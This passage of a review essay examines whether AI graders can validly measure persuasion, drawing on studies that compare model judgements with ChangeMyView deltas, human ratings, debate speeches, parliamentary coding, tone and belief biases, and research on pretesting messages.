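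The experts may add variety, but they don't represent the views of real economists or legal scholars. The datasets contain only one overall score per argument, so Jin and colleagues trained every expert to predict that score. A trained scorer can also learn whatever else influenced the people who made its training judgements. Dementaviciute and colleagues mention a scorer trained on human judgements that partly depended on text length.

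### Asking a simulated persuadee

A researcher can simulate a persuadee by giving a model a view to defend, asking how much it agrees with a claim, letting another model argue with it, and asking again. In one method that Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted, the score is the change in stance divided by the room left for change. If the persuadee moves from 4 to 5 on a scale that ends at 7, it has moved one of three possible points, so the persuader scores 0.33. Other methods measure what the persuadee does, such as how much money it gives to a model playing a con artist.

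Han and colleagues found language models too easy to influence, so they described each simulated forum user as someone who holds their position firmly and does not easily accept other views. This may make the conversations more realistic, but it also means the researchers partly decide how much persuasion they find. It is safer to use the scores to compare two persuaders against the same simulated user than to estimate how many people either would convince.

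### Matching ChangeMyView deltas

Before trusting a grader, researchers compare its answers with a human record. The records differ a great deal.

| Validation | What the grader had to match |
|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Whether a poster awarded a delta |
| Ocampo and colleagues | One crowdworker's choice between two arguments |
| Jin and colleagues | How many annotators would recommend an argument |
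| Sternlicht and colleagues | Ratings of whether a speech was a good opening speech |
| Liu | Trained coders' scores for how well politicians deliberated |

Only Han and colleagues used a record of people changing their minds. They had their grader score real exchanges from ChangeMyView and compared the scores with the deltas, which users award when a reply changes their view. The effect score had a ROC-AUC of 96.0. To calculate it, researchers pair every exchange that won a delta with every exchange that didn't, and find the percentage of pairs in which the grader scored the winner higher, counting ties as half. If three winning exchanges score 8, 7 and 5, and two others score 6 and 3, the winner scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 83. Guessing would give 50 on average, and a perfect grader would get 100.

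The 96.0 is impressive, but the task was easy. The grader's instructions were to judge the effect from the poster's own responses, and it could read the last one. Posters who award a delta explain how their view changed, so the grader mostly had to recognise a change of mind that the poster had already reported. That ability would be useful for searching old conversations in which nobody awarded deltas. The score doesn't show that the grader could predict from the neighbour's argument about buses whether the resident would change their mind.

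The other two scores are closer to predictions because the grader had instructions to concentrate on the persuader's performance. Their ROC-AUCs were 76.6 for quality and 75.0 for fit with the person. These may still be too high, since the grader read the same responses and gave all three scores in one answer. A poster's thanks could have made the preceding argument look better to the grader.

A harder test removed the poster's last response and had a simulated poster write a new one. The grader's effect scores for the rewritten exchanges had a ROC-AUC of 66.9 against the real deltas, or 60.5 when the simulated poster had no personality profile. Both are better than guessing but far below 96.0. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* also found little agreement with deltas when models saw only the original post and one reply. Kappas ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, where 0 is chance agreement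 and 1 is perfect agreement.

Han and colleagues also had five people hold 50 conversations with an AI persuader, then repeated the conversations with simulated versions of those people. The average effect scores were similar (4.94 for the people and 4.77 for the simulations), and scores for matching conversations had a correlation of 0.45. This is moderate support for the simulations. But the AI grader scored both sets, so the comparison shows that it gave them similar scores and doesn't test whether the people changed their minds.

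### Matching ratings of argument quality

The best grader in Ocampo and colleagues' study, Llama-70B with examples in its instructions, matched the human choice in 52.9% of pairs. Always giving the most common human answer would have matched 46.9%. The researchers describe the agreement as moderate because its kappa was 0.493. But they also report a kappa of about 0.43 for always giving the same answer, when by the usual definition it should be exactly 0. The percentages are therefore a better guide, and they show only a small advantage.

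The rankings were more successful. The ranking from Llama-70B's choices correlated with the ranking from human choices at about 0.48, compared with 0.12 for always giving the same answer. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed, and some of the grader's apparent mistakes may have been the crowdworkers'.

Rankings can be better than individual judgements because random errors tend to cancel out. If a grader picks the better of two persuaders 60% of the time and its errors are independent, it will favour the better one in a majority of 100 comparisons about 97% of the time. This is probably the best argument for AI grading, since most evaluators want to compare whole systems rather than judge a single argument. The argument fails if the errors all go in the same direction. More comparisons would not correct a grader that always preferred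 the more courteous persuader.

Jin and colleagues' grader had a correlation of 0.64 with human scores on the larger IBM dataset, where it was tested on topics absent from its training, and 0.54 on the smaller one. A correlation of 0.64 means the grader's scores could account for about 41% of the variation in human scores. The best alternatives built on the same language model reached 0.62 and 0.51, so inventing experts and the researchers' other refinements helped only a little.

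Some graders have done better at choosing between two texts. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that their main grader, GPT-4o, matched 77% of 211 human verdicts on which of two written explanations was better. *MA²P* (2026) compared a smaller OpenAI model with two computer science students who judged which of two AI persuaders had given the better response. The weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.549. Nobody had tried to persuade the students themselves of anything.

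### Rating debate speeches

Sternlicht and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of human and AI judgement. They used speeches that IBM researchers had collected to evaluate Project Debater, a system built to debate people. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, which were transcribed from recordings. The other 479 came from Project Debater and other automated systems, some of which combined arguments written by people. Sternlicht and colleagues asked 23 models the same question that the human raters had answered.

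To test whether a model could replace an individual rater, they measured the agreement between pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches. They then replaced one person with a model and measured the agreement again. Several models did about as well as the people they replaced, and Alibaba's Qwen-72B did better.

The researchers also compared each model's ranking of all the speeches with the ranking from the average of the 15 human ratings. Larger models generally came closer to the human ranking, with a marked improvement at around 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). There were exceptions, such as OpenAI's o3, which did comparatively badly despite being one of the most advanced models in the study. Asking models to justify their scores before giving them helped most of the larger models slightly but made some smaller ones worse.

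The two tests sometimes gave different results for which model was more like a person. Llama-8B did better than the larger Llama-70B at replacing individual raters but worse at ranking speeches. The researchers attribute this to Llama-8B spreading its scores across the scale more as people do. Researchers therefore need to decide whether they want a grader that uses the scale as people do or one that ranks arguments in the same order as people do.

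Even models that ranked speeches much as people did gave lower scores overall and left a wider gap between strong and weak speeches. Qwen-72B and people both gave the human debaters' speeches about 4 out of 5. But Qwen-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, a much older OpenAI model, about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. The gap between the two kinds of speech was therefore about 2.5 points for Qwen-72B and less than one point for people. An evaluator who relied on the model would rank the speeches correctly but greatly overestimate the difference between them. Averaging 15 people's ratings smooths out extremes, which may explain some of the contrast with a single model's scores.

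Sternlicht and colleagues conclude that larger models approximate individual human judgements in some respects but differ substantially in their overall judging behaviour. When five of the best graders compared new speeches by GPT-4.1 with those of the expert debaters, all five preferred GPT-4.1's. The result may be right, but the researchers had no human ratings of the new speeches and had checked the graders only on speeches by human debaters and much weaker systems. GPT-4.1's speeches had neat paragraphs and a clear structure, while the debaters' speeches were transcripts of people talking, so the graders may have rewarded the presentation.

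Combining several strong graders did not bring them any closer to human judgement, perhaps because they make similar mistakes. That would weaken the argument that errors cancel out, since adding more models won't remove an error they share. The study can't show whether tone causes such errors, because the human raters gave only one overall score, which included the strength of the arguments and the style.

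### Replacing a trained coder

Political scientists who study deliberation train people to code speeches for qualities such as giving reasons. The work is slow, and most studies cover no more than a few thousand speeches. Liu tested whether four AI models together could replace one of the human coders on 200 contributions to House of Commons debates about public safety. The contributions were coded for how well speakers justified their claims, whether they respected social groups, and whether they engaged with counterarguments.

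The table gives agreement as AC1, with kappa in brackets. Both correct for chance agreement, but when coders give almost everything the same score, kappa can fall close to zero while AC1 stays high.

| Quality | Two human coders | AI and lead coder | AI and second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.78 (0.12) | 0.74 (0.10) | 0.87 (0.57) |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 (0.25) | 0.89 (0.23) | 0.93 (0.40) |
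| Counterarguments | 0.48 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.10) | 0.76 (0.17) |

Liu decided in advance that the AI could replace a human coder if its agreement with the lead coder was reliably within 0.10 of the agreement between the two human coders. The AI met this standard on all three qualities when agreement was measured by AC1.

The low kappas show why passing was not very demanding. Most speeches got the middle score for respect. If two coders each gave the middle score to a random 90% of speeches, they would agree on at least 81% without reading any of them. The human coders often agreed that a speech was ordinary but rarely on which speeches stood out. On counterarguments, the lead coder gave the top score to 48% of speeches and the second coder to 1%. An AI can match that level of agreement without being accurate. Liu first chose kappa as the main measure, then changed to AC1 because the scores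 were so bunched. The change is reasonable, but it makes the agreement look much better.

The last column is more encouraging because the AI agreed with the second coder much more than the lead coder did on justification and counterarguments, with a kappa of 0.57 on justification. Liu, the lead coder, wrote the coding instructions and suggests that the models followed them faithfully. If so, AI coders could make it practical to study justification across whole parliaments, though Liu recommends that people keep checking the counterargument scores. None of the three scores measures persuasion, and the respect score covers insults to social groups, so a politician could mock an opponent without losing a point.

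### From ratings to changed minds

An AI grader that matches human ratings is useful when someone wants to know how people would rate an argument. A teacher might use one to give students feedback on draft speeches. Dementaviciute and colleagues report that AI graders generally agree well with people when they score arguments, but that the evidence is mixed for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour.

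Agreement at one step doesn't guarantee agreement at the next. Suppose a grader's scores have a correlation of 0.64 with human ratings, like Jin and colleagues' grader, and human ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with attitude change. The correlation between the grader's scores and attitude change could then be anywhere in the range

> (0.64 × 0.5) ± √((1 − 0.64²) × (1 − 0.5²))

which runs from about −0.35 to 0.99. At the bottom of the range, the arguments that the grader scored highest would tend to persuade people least. That could happen if the grader agreed with people mainly about features that raise ratings without changing minds, and a civil tone might be one of them. To narrow the range, researchers would have to give the grader arguments from an experiment that measured attitude change and compare its scores with the results.

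## Do AI graders mistake tone for argument quality?

The clearest proof would come from giving AI graders the same argument in two tones and measuring how much each version persuades people. A grader told to judge only the reasons is wrong if it consistently scores the two high-street replies differently. If it is told to judge persuasiveness, a gap in scores is an error only when it doesn't match the difference in the replies' effect on people. Suppose the civil reply scores half a standard deviation higher but changes people's views by only 0.05 standard deviations more. The grader would greatly overstate how much civility persuades, even if human readers, who also mark rude arguments down, gave the replies the same ratings as the grader did.

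None of the following studies does all of this, so their evidence is indirect. They show that graders respond to many things besides argument quality, but give little evidence that tone is an important one.

### Rewriting answers with contempt

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, came closest to the grading half of this test. They collected AI models' answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning. They changed the surface of each answer in seven ways, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version, and had AI graders score the results from 1 to 10.

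One of the seven changes was to tone. In one example, the question is where a man is if he is lying on soft moss and looking up at the trees. The original answer is a forest, because moss and trees are typically found there. In the contemptuous rewrite, which begins "How could this be any clearer?", the moss is wretched and the forest is miserable. The favourable rewrite uses neutral, scholarly words such as "taxonomically". Both rewrites keep the original reasoning and answer.

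The table gives the average effects on scores from Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model that gave the unaltered answers 5.84.

| Change to the answer | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Contemptuous rewrite | −0.07 |
| Scholarly rewrite | +0.17 |
| Note that the answer was carefully revised | +0.77 |
| Note that most reviewers rated it well | −0.46 |
| "Citation needed" after its claims | −0.79 |
| Note that its author is a known extremist | −0.94 |
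| Note that most reviewers rated it badly | −1.56 |

Contempt lowered an answer's score by about 0.05 standard deviations, and by no more than 0.11 points on any of the nine benchmarks. The grader had instructions to be very strict, which kept scores near the middle of the scale and left plenty of room for them to fall. An invented note about other reviewers lowered scores more than 20 times as much as contempt did, so this grader was very easy to influence by other means.

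Xu and colleagues also checked whether people thought the rewrites had made the answers worse. Computer science students compared 250 rewrites that changed tone with their originals, and their average rating of overall quality was 2.97, where 3 meant equally good. They rated the rewrite worse only 5.2% of the time. These figures don't separate contemptuous rewrites from scholarly ones, so a dislike of one could have offset a liking for the other in the average. But if half the rewrites were contemptuous, the students rated those worse at most about 10% of the time.

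The small effect of contempt may not carry over to arguments between people. The sample rewrite is scornful about moss, but it doesn't insult people who disagree. Most of the questions also have a correct answer, which makes the responses easier to grade on substance than arguments about whether to close a high street. And the grader scored one answer at a time, so it couldn't compare a rude version directly with a polite one.

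Xu and colleagues tested seven graders but broke the results down by type of change only for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the more easily biased open models in the study. Unfavourable changes of all kinds lowered its scores by an average of 0.85 points, compared with 0.36 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It would be surprising if GPT-4.1 penalised contempt much more severely, but the published averages can't rule it out.

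The researchers also examined a grader's activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes from text as it reads. A simple program could use these to tell altered answers from originals almost perfectly, even when the score hadn't changed. Its ROC-AUC was about 97, where guessing gets 50. A grader's activations can therefore reflect a change in how an answer is presented without that change affecting the score.

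For three of the unfavourable changes, the researchers worked out the typical shift in activations and added it to the activations for an unaltered answer. The score then moved as if someone had altered the text. Subtracting the shift from an altered answer returned the score nearly to its original level, while random shifts of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that the shifts can cause biased scores, and it may eventually help developers catch biased grading. But it adds little about tone, because tone had almost no effect on scores.

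### Turning emotion up and down

Rude arguments are often emotional, so a grader that gave emotional arguments lower scores might seem to be penalizing rudeness. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* tested people and 11 language models on the same English and German arguments. Each of the 250 test cases began with two arguments for the same side of an issue, one emotional and one not. GPT-4o wrote a calmer version of the emotional argument and a more emotional version of the other.

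People compared each version of an argument with the other argument in its pair, not with its own rewrite, because a direct comparison might have prompted them to apply a general belief about whether emotion belongs in arguments. If an emotional argument seemed more convincing than its rival but its calmer version did not, the researchers concluded that emotion had helped. Crowdworkers rated how similar the originals and rewrites were in content at 4.5 out of 5 on average, where 4 allowed small differences in detail.

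Changing the emotion in an argument usually left verdicts the same, in about 54% to 62% of comparisons for people and 48% to 68% for the models. When the verdict changed, emotion helped more often than it hurt for all but one of the models. People showed the same tendency with parliamentary speeches. But in a German collection on topics like health, law and finance, more emotion made arguments less convincing in 30% of comparisons and more convincing in 14%.

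The models were much worse at identifying which arguments emotion would help than at estimating how often it would help. The researchers measured this with macro F1, which averages a model's accuracy across the possible outcomes, weighting each equally. A perfect model would score 1, and guessing among three outcomes would score about 0.33. Even with the most favourable of three prompts, the models scored between 0.32 and 0.49. Some of the mismatch reflects disagreement among the five human judges, who all chose the same answer in at most 16% of comparisons.

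The wording of the prompt also affected two of the weaker models. When the prompt included a sample answer that mentioned a logical fallacy, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest model in the study marked emotional arguments down more often than up, perhaps because the example led them to treat emotion as a fallacy. An evaluator could accidentally make a grader stricter about tone in the same way, by choosing an example in which a rude argument is also a bad one.

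### What wins over people and models on ChangeMyView

Both of these studies compared graders with human ratings. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* compared models with people who had publicly reported a change of view. The researchers paired each of 3,016 replies that had won a delta on ChangeMyView with a reply to the same post that had not won one. Eight models then read each reply separately, playing the person who wrote the post, and decided whether it had changed their view.

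Their agreement with the real posters was slight. Kappa measures it as the share of the possible improvement over chance that a grader achieves:

> kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Half the replies had won a delta, so a model that ignored the text would agree with the posters 50% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with them 58.9% of the time, which is 17.8% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The models agreed with one another much more than any of them agreed with the posters, so they seem to share ways of judging replies that people don't.

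To identify those habits, the researchers related the decisions to nine features of the posts and replies and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance is odds of 1. An odds ratio of 1.15 means that the odds of success are 1.15 times as high when the feature has a higher value, which would raise a 50% chance to 53.5%. An odds ratio below 1 means that a higher value goes with lower odds of success.

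| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other sites | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words not found in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Lists and other formatting | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.05 |
| "We", "our" and similar words | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

The other three features described the original post: its length, how often it used words like "I", and how definite it sounded.

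People and models both favoured long replies with links. They differed most on novelty: people were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. People's response to assertive wording was statistically significant and the models' was not, but the two estimates are close, so this doesn't show that people and models differ on it.

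Civility was not among the nine features, so these results can't show whether the models rewarded it. The closest sign of warmth was "we", which speakers often use to suggest that they and their listeners are on the same side. The models were less likely to accept replies that used it more, which is some evidence against the idea that they simply like a friendly manner. But "we" is a poor measure of friendliness, because it can be conciliatory ("We could both be wrong about the buses"), dismissive ("we all know you're wrong") or just a normal way to propose a policy ("we should tax sugar").

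The researchers also had another model label the replies for appeals to reason, emotion and credibility. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of the real posters but only 24% of the simulated ones on average, though the comparison is rough because there were only about 60 such replies. Replies that combined emotion with credibility, for example by mentioning personal experience or expertise, persuaded 43% of real posters and 49% of simulated ones. The models seemed to give more weight to signs of authority and less to feeling than people did.

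That might disadvantage an angry reply, but it would equally disadvantage a kind one that relied on sympathy. The study is also correlational, so the models could have been responding to something other than the features themselves. Replies that cite credentials may have better evidence, and replies close to the original post may engage with its reasoning more directly.

### Mistaking agreement for persuasiveness

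The best-documented fault in AI graders is that they give higher marks to conclusions they have been trained to accept. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, using claims with no supporting reasons. They asked models to rate the persuasiveness of "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" on a scale from 1 to 7. Human raters gave both a 1. In the researchers' example, a model gave the false claim a 1 and the true one a 6, and praised the true one for relying on evidence and scientific consensus.

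All 15 models tested had this bias. For harmful claims such as stereotypes and dangerous advice, the average gap between the scores for a claim and its negation ranged from 0.8 to 2.6 points across models. The largest gap for misinformation was 3.4 points, more than half the scale's range. In some cases, a single sentence that the model had been trained to accept scored 6 or 7 while a well-developed argument for the other side scored 1 or 2.

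The researchers tried four prompts, including one that told the model to judge the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. None of them removed the bias for harmful claims or misinformation, and explicit instructions to be independent made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of the conditions tested. In 88% of the failures, the model wrote in its explanation that the sentence lacked evidence but still rated it highly, often because it was generally accepted as true. Asking a grader to explain itself therefore doesn't reliably keep its opinions out of the score.

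To see where the bias comes from, Zahraei and colleagues tested versions of one open model, Tulu 3, from three successive stages of training:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good example answers.
2. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to favour the one marked as better.
3. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it practises tasks whose answers a program can check.

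With the first prompt, the gap for misinformation was 2.44 points after the first stage, 3.29 after the second and 3.14 after the third. Preference training strengthened an existing bias, and the last stage did little to reduce it. The researchers blame the training data rather than the method. They may be right, but each stage changed both, so the comparison can't separate their effects. To do that, they would need to train the model on different data with the same method.

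Higher scores for true claims might be justified because truth is part of what makes an argument good. To test this, the researchers invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, about whom there were no facts. They trained a model on 1,002 documents praising Anvik, and its rating for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, while its ratings for strong arguments against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect, raising "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" from 1 to 7. These are the most striking examples, and the average shifts were between about 1.0 and 1.7 points. The results show that giving a model a belief can change how persuasive it rates an argument, even when the belief has no basis in fact.

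The same bias appeared in longer texts. When two debaters gave identically structured speeches, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored the one arguing against harmful stereotypes 2.2 points higher on average. OLMo 3's gap was 0.4 points, but it grew to 2.9 when the model had to explain its reasoning. Gemma also took 3.4 points off well-written essays because of their conclusions, while Llama-3.1-8B took off only 0.2.

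In real debates, a grader's bias against certain positions could easily be mistaken for a bias about tone. Suppose a grader takes 2 points off any argument for a position it has been trained to reject, and that 60% of rude arguments but only 30% of civil ones defend such positions. The rude arguments will score 0.6 points lower on average, even if the grader ignores tone. Researchers measuring the effect of tone therefore have to give the rude and civil versions of an argument the same conclusion, and repeat the comparison for conclusions the grader favours and ones it doesn't.

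The speaker's politics, as well as the conclusion, can affect how a language model receives an argument. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) turned 5,376 debates from Debate.org into conversations with language models and ran nearly 150,000 more with simulated users. Each model first gave its view of a political statement, then a user argued with it over five turns. Other models judged whether it had accepted the user's arguments.

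The models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a left-wing user opposes a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user opposes it because the state is overreaching. Since the users give different reasons, the models may have been responding to those reasons rather than to the users' politics. Training the models on different political material, from Wikipedia or the AI-generated encyclopedia Grokipedia, could largely remove or reverse the pattern.

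How knowledgeable the user seemed also made a difference. The user's rhetorical style mattered less, but the styles tested were emotional appeals, factual argument and rhetorical questions. Any of these can be polite or rude, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of civility. The study suggests that graders could treat two equally courteous people differently because of their politics, which a test of tone alone would miss.

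### Content and presentation in legal arguments

Skilful presentation in general, of which courtesy is only a small part, could also sway a grader. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tests whether models respond more to the legal content of an argument or to its rhetorical form. It uses 15 court cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, so that neither side was obviously right. Four AI models wrote arguments as advocates, and 20 versions of other models, some similar to those four, decided the cases.

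In the most unequal matchups, every AI judge favored the stronger advocate, who won between 63% and 90% of the time depending on the judge. The advocates argued both sides of the cases, so this advantage must have come from their arguments rather than the side they were on. But it could reflect better legal points, better writing or both.

To separate tone from content, the researchers had an advocate argue against a copy of itself and gave only one of the two a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. Both should have written in much the same way, so an advantage for the informed copy would mostly reflect better content. The informed copy won more often in all eight tests, with success rates from 51% to 68%, although only one result was statistically significant on its own. Eight wins out of eight would be unlikely by chance if the tests were independent, but they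 reused the same two advocates and 15 cases, so the evidence is a little weaker than that.

The judges therefore paid some attention to content. The uninformed copy could often work out the main legal arguments from the facts, so the small advantage doesn't mean that presentation explains everything else. The researchers didn't tell any advocate to be rude, and an argument can have clear structure, confident wording and apt examples without being especially respectful, so the result doesn't show that the judges were rewarding courtesy either.

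Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments by different advocates and chose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate put it last. The AI judges may have been responding to something that lawyers consider unimportant. But the graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs (kappa = 0.116), so their choices didn't provide a clear human standard.

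When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. The highest rate came from the smallest OpenAI model with almost no reasoning allowed. Anyone testing whether a grader prefers the civil reply therefore needs to show it the two replies in both orders, because an order effect could hide a preference about tone or be mistaken for one.

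### Rude agents that win debates

If AI models always favoured civility, rude AI debaters should lose to polite ones. Mangold (2025), in *The High Cost of Incivility*, had pairs of AI agents debate topics such as whether to ban gambling, with each trying to convince the other. In some debates, one randomly chosen agent had instructions to be toxic, at one of three levels:

- Mild toxicity was sarcastic, smug and passive-aggressive.
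- Moderate toxicity was condescending, and dismissed the other agent's arguments as idiotic or irrelevant.
- Heavy toxicity was hostile and cruel, with insults and open contempt.

A debate ended when an agent replied that it was "convinced", or when a separate moderator model judged that the two agents agreed. *Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026) repeated the experiment with two more models and analysed who won. Toxic agents won between 60% and 75% of their debates, depending on the model and the side they argued.

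The paper's introduction describes toxic agents as needing fewer rounds to convince their opponents, but its results show the opposite. Toxic debates were 22% to 143% longer, across every model and level of toxicity. An agent instructed to dismiss opposing arguments as idiotic is unlikely to say that one of them has convinced it, so it could win more often just by refusing to concede until its polite opponent does.

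The published figures allow a rough check of this. In polite debates between two GPT-OSS agents, each agent gave way half the time on average, and the debates averaged 7.69 turns. Each agent therefore gave way about 6.5 times per 100 turns (0.5 ÷ 7.69). When one agent was toxic, its polite opponent gave way in about 63% of debates, but these averaged 12.3 turns, so it gave way only about 5.1 times per 100 turns. The table gives the same calculation for all three models, averaged across levels of toxicity.

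| Model | Turns in polite debates | Turns in toxic debates | Each agent gave way, polite debates | Polite agent gave way to toxic one | Toxic agent gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9.5 | 11.7 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 7.7 | 12.3 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3 | 16.1 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

The last three columns are rates per 100 turns, counting every win as a concession by the other agent. Per turn, polite agents conceded no more often to toxic opponents than to polite ones, and for two of the models they conceded about a fifth less often. The toxic agents won because they conceded much less often themselves. Their success is therefore better evidence that stubborn agents win these debates than that models find rudeness persuasive.

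The agents wrote new arguments in each debate, so the content also varied. Toxic instructions may have led them to choose different points or to spend more words attacking their opponents. For two of the models, going first helped about as much as being toxic, and the opening agent won between 66% and 69% of debates. Llama often refused to write heavily toxic debates, leaving too few to analyse, so its results cover only the two milder levels.

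Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold also conclude that severe toxicity made GPT-OSS agents less successful. But the figures they cite are win rates for the two sides of the debate, which add up to 100% at each toxicity level. They measure how often the side in favour won, not how often the toxic agent won, so they can't support the conclusion.

These agents simulated people being persuaded and were not asked to score the arguments. Still, rudeness made the three models at most slightly harder to convince, and none of them responded to insults by refusing to concede at all.

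### Where a bias about tone could still come from

There is strong evidence that AI graders are sensitive to belief and presentation more broadly, because researchers changed one thing at a time and measured the effect on scores. Reversing a claim by changing a single word could move a rating by 5 points out of 7, and adding an invented note about reviewers moved one by 1.6 out of 10. But the one experiment that rewrote answers in a contemptuous tone while keeping their content the same moved the score by 0.07. The claim that AI graders mistake courtesy for quality is therefore unproven, and a large general bias looks less likely than critics suggest.

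The contempt result covers only one small model, though, and graders are trained differently. Preference training might teach a model to avoid writing insults, and the model might then mark down other people's arguments for containing them. That would resemble the bias that Zahraei and colleagues found for beliefs, but they varied the arguments' claims, not their politeness.

Graders trained to predict human ratings are at the greatest risk of mistaking tone for argument quality. If people rate rude arguments one point lower than civil ones that give the same reasons, a grader predicts their ratings most accurately by doing the same. Improving its agreement with people would therefore teach it the human halo effect, and the usual check against human ratings would show this as an improvement.

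## Does a high persuasiveness rating predict a change of mind?

Even an AI grader that copied human raters perfectly would measure persuasion badly if people's ratings didn't track changes of mind. Health campaigners had this problem long before AI graders existed. Before broadcasting an anti-smoking advert, they often do message pretesting, in which they show several candidates to a sample of people, ask how convincing each one is, and choose the winner. This works only if the adverts people rate highest also change people most.

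### Picking the better of two messages

Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, reviewed the evidence on whether persuasiveness ratings predict actual effects in the *Journal of Communication* in 2018. He compared messages for which researchers had both collected ratings and measured effects. Across 151 pairs of messages, the one with the higher rating was more effective in 58% of cases, which was not a statistically significant difference from the 50% expected by chance. When he ranked the messages within each of 35 studies by rating and by effect, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.05, which is practically zero.

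Ratings could be better at predicting persuasion than O'Keefe's 58% suggests. If the pairs were independent, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 66%. The studies may also have misjudged which message was more effective. Suppose the better message in each pair beats the other by 0.2 standard deviations and 50 people see each one. By chance, the worse message will then do better in about 16% of studies, so even a perfect rating would seem right only 84% of the time. An observed 58% would correspond to a true success rate of about 62%. If the real differences were half as large, the true rate would be about 71%. Even then, someone using ratings to choose between two messages would pick the wrong one about 29% of the time.

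### What defenders of ratings have shown

The same journal published replies that year. Joseph Cappella argued that perceived effectiveness is a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Davis and Duke argued that the success of real public health campaigns supports using the measure to plan such campaigns.

Defenders of persuasiveness ratings often cite a 2007 meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, which combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message and their attitudes, after correcting for unreliable measurement. This shows that people who rate a message highly tend to hold attitudes closer to its position. It doesn't show whether messages with high ratings persuade more than messages with low ones, which a campaigner needs to know.

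An invented example shows how a persuasiveness rating can differ from a change of mind. Six residents each read one of two leaflets about closing the high street, rate its persuasiveness from 0 to 10, and report how many points their opinion moved.

| Reader | Leaflet | Rating | Opinion change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | A | 6 | 3 |
| Cleo | A | 8 | 5 |
| Dev | B | 3 | 2 |
| Ella | B | 5 | 4 |
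| Finn | B | 7 | 6 |

Across the six people, ratings and opinion change have a correlation of 0.83. But anyone who chose the leaflet with the higher average rating would choose the one that changes opinions less. Leaflet A has an average rating of 6, compared with 5 for leaflet B, but it changes opinions by 3 points, compared with 4.

This pattern could arise if ratings partly measure how ready someone is to change. A smoker who has already set a date for quitting may find an anti-smoking advert convincing, while a committed smoker calls it stupid. If the first smoker then quits, the ratings will have predicted it even if the advert had no effect. The same could happen with arguments, since people who already half agree with the neighbour will probably give the neighbour's reply a higher score.

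Defenders have also tried to show that people find a message effective before it persuades them. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* fitted statistical models to two surveys about messages that use fear, and the models in which ratings led to persuasion matched the data better. But each survey measured everything at once, so it is hard to establish which came first. Even if a good impression helps to persuade someone, a message can also persuade in other ways, such as by telling people something new.

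Better evidence comes from a randomised trial of vaping-prevention adverts, in which the videos with higher ratings also worked better. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) cites the trial against the critics, to support using ratings as a proxy. The trial assigned 1,514 American teenagers to watch either adverts from a government campaign or neutral videos about vaping each week for three weeks. On a five-point scale of how far a video put them off vaping, the adverts averaged 3.89 and the neutral videos 2.91. At the end, the teenagers who had seen the adverts were less open to vaping, averaging 2.18 on a four-point scale compared with 2.36 for those who had seen the neutral videos.

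This was an easy comparison, however, because the neutral videos weren't designed to persuade. They were plain text read aloud, on subjects such as how vapes are made. Campaigners usually have to choose between messages that are all meant to persuade. When the trial compared two such messages, adverts about the health harms of vaping got significantly higher ratings than adverts about addiction (3.99 compared with 3.80). Teenagers who saw the health adverts ended up slightly less open to vaping than those who saw the addiction adverts (2.16 compared with 2.21), but chance could easily explain that difference. Ratings can probably distinguish a serious attempt at persuasion from a neutral video, but the trial doesn't show that they can distinguish between two serious attempts.

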